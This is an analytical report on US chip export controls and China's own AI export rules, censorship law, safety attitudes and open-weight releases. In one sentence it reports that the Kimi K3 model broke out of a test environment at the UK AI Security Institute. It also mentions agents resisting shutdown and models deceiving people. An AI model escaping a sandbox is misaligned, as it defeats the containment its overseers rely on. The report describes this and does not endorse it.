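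China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity is of little use for AI without chips. A longer lead in models wouldn't reassure someone worried about China's electricity supply. Qian relies mostly on conversations and commentary, which are better evidence of how people in Washington talk than of what they would do.

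The record so far supports Qian. The gap in Epoch's index has been as wide as 14 months since 2023, within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants, and American labs didn't use it to slow down. A defender of the controls can answer that models were less dangerous then, so the labs had less reason to slow down.

There is some evidence that a close rival discourages regulation. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 did well in July, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. His argument fits Anthropic's claim that governments hesitate to make rules when they might fall behind. But Sacks opposed heavy regulation long before Kimi K3, so the model's success may have given him an argument without changing anyone's mind.

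The opposite charge, that the controls themselves drive China to race, also has only partial support. Beijing started its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so the controls didn't create China's ambition. They did give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

### What Southeast Asia pays

The harm from chip controls to other countries became visible in November 2026. The bank Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, it is above 45 per cent even on the lower estimate, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026).

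Much of this capacity is financed with debt. Since 2023 banks have arranged $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in the region, and Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders. The Business Times cites a model in which the owner of a mostly debt-funded cluster of Nvidia B200s has to rent it out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. If an owner with every chip rented lost a third of that business, utilisation would fall to 67 per cent and the owner would start losing money.

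Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of the year, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), but its government has still cooperated with Washington. After the US blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms on 24 November, the Malaysian trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to serve them.

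Most analysts expect limited damage to Malaysia's data centre builders. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, a Macquarie analyst predicted a "slowdown, not a halt". *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), also in The Business Times, reports that the builders work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose expansion should cushion the loss.

The exemption that lets American companies avoid the new licence requirement supports part of Beijing's complaint. It will tend to move business from Chinese-linked operators to American ones, whether or not it is justified on security grounds.

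The controls also have drawbacks for Washington. Before the November rule, Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that American officials might have deliberately left rentals unrestricted because doing so gave the government insight into Chinese companies' activities, kept customers for American cloud services and held a restriction in reserve as leverage. Chinese labs that move to domestic chips will be harder to monitor.

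### The price in the talks

The controls haven't prevented the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

The agreements so far require little of the United States or China, and no one can know what China would have accepted without the chip controls. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity, so the controls are likely to be a bigger obstacle in any negotiation over limits on AI development.

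### How much of the containment argument holds up

Beijing is right that the controls restrict civilian as well as military AI. Delays to Moonshot's releases, for example, would affect ordinary customers far more than soldiers. Beijing is also right that the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, that other countries bear some of the burden, and that American cloud companies stand to gain.

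Delaying powerful open-weight models benefits anyone defending a computer network, including in China, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the purpose of chip controls is "dominance, not safety". The evidence also doesn't support the claim, popular in Chinese state media, that the controls have failed. They had many loopholes until November 2026, so nobody has yet seen what the controls do without those loopholes.

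The evidence should be clearer over the next year, once the February 2027 deadline for licensing existing rentals has passed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect the later training that produces smaller updates, while the loss of rented compute affects the long first stage of training that produces flagship models. If updates arrive on time but flagship models are late, the chip controls are the more likely cause. If both arrive on time and the gap stays near six months, the controls matter less than either government thinks.

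The Commerce Department's licensing decisions will be evidence of Washington's motive. Security will be the more plausible explanation if the department approves civilian companies that accept inspection, and containment will be if it refuses nearly all of them. Washington could also test Beijing's sincerity by dropping the revenue share and the American laboratory test for the H200. If Beijing still blocked the purchases, that would show these conditions had not been the main obstacle.

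The most important evidence will be what American labs do with a longer lead. If the lead reaches a year and they use some of it to test their models more thoroughly or release them later, that will be the first real support for Amodei's argument. If they keep the same pace, the controls will still have delayed dangerous Chinese models, but they won't have made American models safer.

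## Does China's own conduct match its criticism?

China's Commerce Ministry had condemned American export controls on AI since 2022, but in October 2026 it proposed some of its own. Chinese companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration had used the same threshold in its Diffusion Rule, which the ministry called a "blatant violation" of trade rules.

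Chinese officials say that AI should be open to everyone, that governments shouldn't use trade as a weapon, and that safety shouldn't be an excuse for holding others back. China keeps to some of these standards much better than to others.

### Open models abroad, closed chatbots at home

Foreigners can use Chinese AI far more freely than Chinese people can use foreign AI. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services let the cyberspace regulator have any foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. The filters also block Hugging Face, where Chinese labs publish their open-weight models for the rest of the world.

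American companies have also shut out Chinese users. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, so lifting China's internet filters wouldn't give users there access to Claude. Still, Beijing objects to drawing lines in AI "along ideological differences" while keeping foreign chatbots out largely because of the political content they might produce.

Chinese chatbots must also follow political rules. As Wang explains, the Interim Measures require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Testers have found that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat the official line. Some of this behavior persists when the models are used abroad. Three European assessments found distorted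 answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some foreign companies tried and failed to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model they had adapted.

China has a much better record on open weights. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in the summer of 2026, observes that Chinese labs provided nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. No American lab lets the public download its best model. Much of the credit belongs to the Chinese companies, which publish weights for commercial reasons, but the government could have stopped them and didn't.

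Beijing's claim to be more open than Washington is therefore fair when it refers to AI models but plainly wrong when it refers to information. The claim about models may be weakening. Alibaba kept its best model closed in April 2026, apparently for business reasons, and released its latest flagship Qwen model this autumn without publishing the weights.

### Minerals, technology and people

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, lasers and chip-making machines. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that it would require licences for goods made abroad with controlled Chinese materials or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Geopolitechs calls this China's first practical use of the extraterritorial clause in its export rules.

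The requirement would have applied once Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent of an item's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). For a laser worth $20,000, that is

20,000 × 0.001 = $20

of Chinese material. A German company with $20 of Chinese metal in its laser would have needed Beijing's permission to sell it to a factory in South Korea. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with American components is 25 per cent, although Washington sets no minimum for some chip-making equipment and controls some goods that contain no American parts at all. The Chinese rules also provided for case-by-case decisions on exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington does it.

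Beijing suspended the October rules within a month, as part of a truce with Trump. In exchange, Washington delayed its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they half own, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

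China has also suspended its older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licences and can't sell to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

China also controls the export of know-how, through a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all. It added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In July 2025 it added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

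The draft of 16 October 2026 would add another 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It would ban exports of six of the 23 and require licences for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. The bans would cover software that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what the state classes as "core data". The licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and architecture of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

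No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The limit of 2 trillion weights matters more, because large Chinese models, like DeepSeek's V3, often use only a small share of their weights for each token. Four Chinese models exceed that limit, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because a high rank for usage, safety or training efficiency could count, so officials could apply it to almost any successful model.

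Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or website, or connect their own software to it, but installing it on foreign infrastructure would count as an export. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, without yet doing so.

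Chinese founders can't easily take their technology out of China. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025, but Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would need an export licence under the new system, no matter where the company had moved. The American rule that treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries as Chinese works similarly.

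By May 2026, top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, officials began applying the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). American export controls restrict what engineers may share with foreigners, but don't restrict travel by the engineers' families.

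Beijing also holds back some of the chips that it accuses Washington of withholding. In July officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, two people told the reporters of CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Compared with ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's total compute, in chips of the same peak speed, that is

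600,000 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 21 per cent.

Meanwhile, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

| Chinese measure | Introduced or reported | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027; licences and military ban remain |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
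| Rare-earth rules for goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Travel approval for top AI staff | May 2026 | In force; extended to some families in September |
| Limits on buying H200s | July 2026 | Small quantities allowed; no large-scale imports |
| Registration of listed AI exports | October 2026 | In force |
| Bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 15 November |

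### Countermeasures or ordinary security rules

Chinese officials present the mineral controls and blacklists mainly as responses to foreign measures, and the timing supports this account. The December 2024 ban followed new American chip controls. The October 2025 package came ten days after the Affiliates Rule and included a similar 50 per cent ownership test, according to a Chinese trade expert in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. In July 2026 the European Union put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its Russia sanctions list, and the next day Beijing restricted exports to 14 European entities.

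Calling the October 2025 rules a countermeasure is a fair answer to the claim that China acted first. But the rules still used trade as a weapon, and under international law a countermeasure is supposed to target the state that committed the original wrong. These rules applied to exporters everywhere, including those in countries that had done nothing to China.

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) gives a second reason that is hard to reconcile with the first. In its remarks on the European entities, it cited national security and non-proliferation as well as the EU's "egregious acts" (MOFCOM, 2026). It had given the same mix of reasons in June, in a published answer to reporters, for restricting exports to ten American entities. If the 14 European entities were likely to spread dangerous weapons, Beijing had no reason to wait for the EU to act first. If they weren't, the ministry was stretching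 national security to cover a trade dispute, which is what it accuses Washington of doing. Suspending a security control in return for a tariff truce raises the same problem, though Washington did that too when it delayed the Affiliates Rule.

Beijing has a better security case for its draft AI export controls. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry argued that criminals or other non-state groups could use self-modifying malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the restrictions would keep AI under human control. American officials give similar reasons for their own rules, and both governments' arguments have some merit.

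Other parts of the draft are harder to explain as security measures. It would ban the export of technology for making solar wafers 70 micrometres thick or less, which has no obvious use in an attack. Under the top-ten condition, a model that qualified only by its rank would stop needing a licence once enough competitors overtook it, although it would be just as dangerous as before. Trump's suggestion that Blackwell chips could go to China once they were no longer the most advanced followed the same logic, and both governments evidently want to protect a lead where they have one.

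The draft is still milder than the American controls. Anyone in Malaysia can download the weights of Kimi K3 today, while an exporter generally needs an American licence to ship a B200 there. How much milder the final version will be depends on how officials apply the top-ten condition and whether the promised "automatic" licences are automatic in practice.

### What Chinese law requires of developers

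China has far more binding AI law than the US federal government, but most of it concerns the content that models generate. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the cyberspace regulator.

The technical standard behind the assessment, first issued in February 2024, requires the developer to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. A second bank contains acceptable questions, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of those. With a sample of 300 from each bank, the model could make at most 15 errors on each test. The second test prevents the developer from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all.

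Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a mark that users can see and another in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised penalties for breaches of cybersecurity, as Wang notes, and its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and improving the monitoring of risks, but doesn't specify which dangers developers must test for.

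None of these rules specifically requires a lab to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether an agent would resist being switched off. The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, a gap like the one in the EU's AI Act.

American federal law doesn't require such tests either, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Trump's task force on state AI laws could challenge it in court.

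### How seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk

The most favourable account is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. It collects statements going back several years. Xi said in July 2026 that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a stop button.

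These are senior people, and they have said much the same thing for years. But MIRI chose the statements to show that China wants to coordinate, and several come from academics who don't make policy. An official also risks very little by addressing a warning to the whole world.

Chinese institutions have done somewhat more than give speeches. In September 2025 a standards committee under the cyberspace regulator published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding on labs.

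The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes founded in 2025, is China's closest counterpart to America's CAISI. MIRI lists the scientists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the association's leaders. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. The association can't block a model's release, so its influence depends on whether officials listen to scientists like Yao.

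State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article of September 2026 is better evidence of what worries the government, because Chen runs a powerful ministry and was writing for domestic readers. He puts the political danger first, warning that hostile forces might use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He also warns of cyberattacks, foreign espionage, and countries that lead in AI and use national security to justify technology controls.

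Chen's article thus includes American export controls among the dangers of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a minister who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection from runaway AI agents, foreign spies or US export controls. Americans who hear Chinese officials endorse AI safety may need to ask which threat they mean.

Chen wants more rules, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) has a subheading stating that technology is outpacing the law. But most of his other points could have come from an American official. He calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition", in Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He wants innovation to be the driving force and security the minimum requirement.

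Chinese labs have done poorly in independent assessments. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba grades in the D range, compared with C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the American labs xAI and Meta did about as badly.

DeepSeek disclosed more than usual that September, when it published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate without the filter it runs on its own service. People who download the weights don't automatically get that filter.

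Some Chinese labs became more careful in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models that were weaker at offensive hacking and better at cyber defence. Moonshot had a particular reason for caution because its Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. In early November, an official at China's economic planning agency promised faster work on safety standards for developers.

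This is the best support for MIRI's view, since the labs gave up abilities some customers would pay for, and did so before the export ban was final. Beijing may instead want to keep a valuable weapon at home. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology doesn't stop the Chinese military from using it, and Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets.

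Critics can also point to how the state uses AI. In July 2025 China joined the other BRICS countries in calling for AI that respects linguistic diversity. But according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report cited by Wang, China uses language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance of their speakers. The October draft would restrict exports of high-performing translation technology for those languages.

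On balance, Beijing seems sincerely worried about catastrophic risk but gives priority to political control and industrial growth. A Chinese company can get into serious trouble if its chatbot says the wrong thing about Xi, while good practice on biological weapons is still mostly voluntary. The October draft suggests this may be changing for cyberattacks, the danger that most directly threatens the state.

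### Whether open weights spread benefits or danger

China's best record on openness is in publishing model weights, but this also creates its most serious safety problem, because a lab that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't recall the copies. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

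The case for publishing is that secrecy may mostly hurt the wrong people. A foreign intelligence service can steal a closed model, distil it or build something similar, while the hospital it attacks can do none of those things. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this argument into a mathematical model. In it, each group finds a substitute for a closed model at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

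e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the chance that each still lacks a substitute is

attackers: e^(−0.95) ≈ 39 per cent; defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 50 per cent.

Publishing the weights at the start would give both groups access at the same time, so it would help defenders more. This supports the Chinese argument that open models spread benefits to people American labs leave out.

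But casual criminals can hardly ever get a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and they gain almost the full value of the release. Whether publication does more good than harm then depends on how much damage they do, how well defenders use the model, and how much it matters that nobody can withdraw it. Commey finds that each policy in the analysis, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. The rates are also assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

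A compromise is to give defenders the model first. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 when it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August. In Commey's model, the head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the lab waits τ years, the probability of that is

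μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If repairs take three months on average, so μ is 4, and λ for attackers is 0.95, a three-month wait succeeds about 57 per cent of the time and a six-month wait about 74 per cent. Waiting a few months would give a good deal of protection, but it would also delay everyone else's access to the model.

The October draft doesn't encourage that patience. As Akin summarises it, AI technology that has entered the public domain would be exempt, even if it belongs to a banned category. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. Transpacifica had argued in the summer that officials could easily limit open releases, and that their failure to do so suggested they weren't worried enough about the security risks. The draft gives officials a way to watch releases, but it still treats a published model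 as no longer needing control, even though publication makes control impossible.

### Hypocrisy and error

With its rare-earth rules of October 2025, Beijing tried to do something similar to what Washington does when it regulates a sale between Malaysia and China because of an American chip. If it is unlawful for Washington to do this, Beijing's rules don't change that.

Inconsistency weakens some kinds of claim. When the Commerce Ministry says that extraterritorial controls violate international law, it is partly asking other governments to trust its reading of the law, which is harder when the ministry has written such controls itself. China's own controls also make it hard to believe that Beijing objects on principle. It probably regards export controls as a normal tool of a powerful country and dislikes being subject to them. The inconsistency most weakens the accusation of bad faith,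 because if protecting a technological lead proves that Washington wants dominance, it also proves that Beijing does.

Some Chinese criticisms can be checked in the text of the American rules, so they don't depend on trusting China. Washington does restrict civilian companies, and its rules do favour American cloud providers in Southeast Asia. Both points are true regardless of China's own controls on rare earth exports.

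American charges against China should be judged by the same standard. In October 2025 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called China's rare-earth rules a "global supply-chain power grab". The description was fair, though Greer was poorly placed to make it because Washington had been regulating foreign-made chips for years. American politicians who object to Beijing's treatment of Manus have to explain the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Financial Times reported that China had stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country, and the TikTok law doesn't make that acceptable.

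American officials also criticise Chinese labs for weak safeguards while opposing strict safety rules at home, but this hypocrisy doesn't make DeepSeek's models any safer. The Trump administration's order that federal agencies avoid buying "woke" AI doesn't make Chinese censorship harmless either. The order restricts what the government buys, while the Chinese rules restrict what a company may offer to the public.

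The two governments do not always come out equal when judged by the same standard. China is worse on free expression and on letting its engineers travel, and the United States is worse on sharing its best models. The United States has used extraterritorial trade controls for longer and more widely, and China has shown that it is willing to use them too. A carmaker in Thailand that needs American chips and Chinese magnets can object to both sets of rules, and neither government can defend its own by citing the other's.
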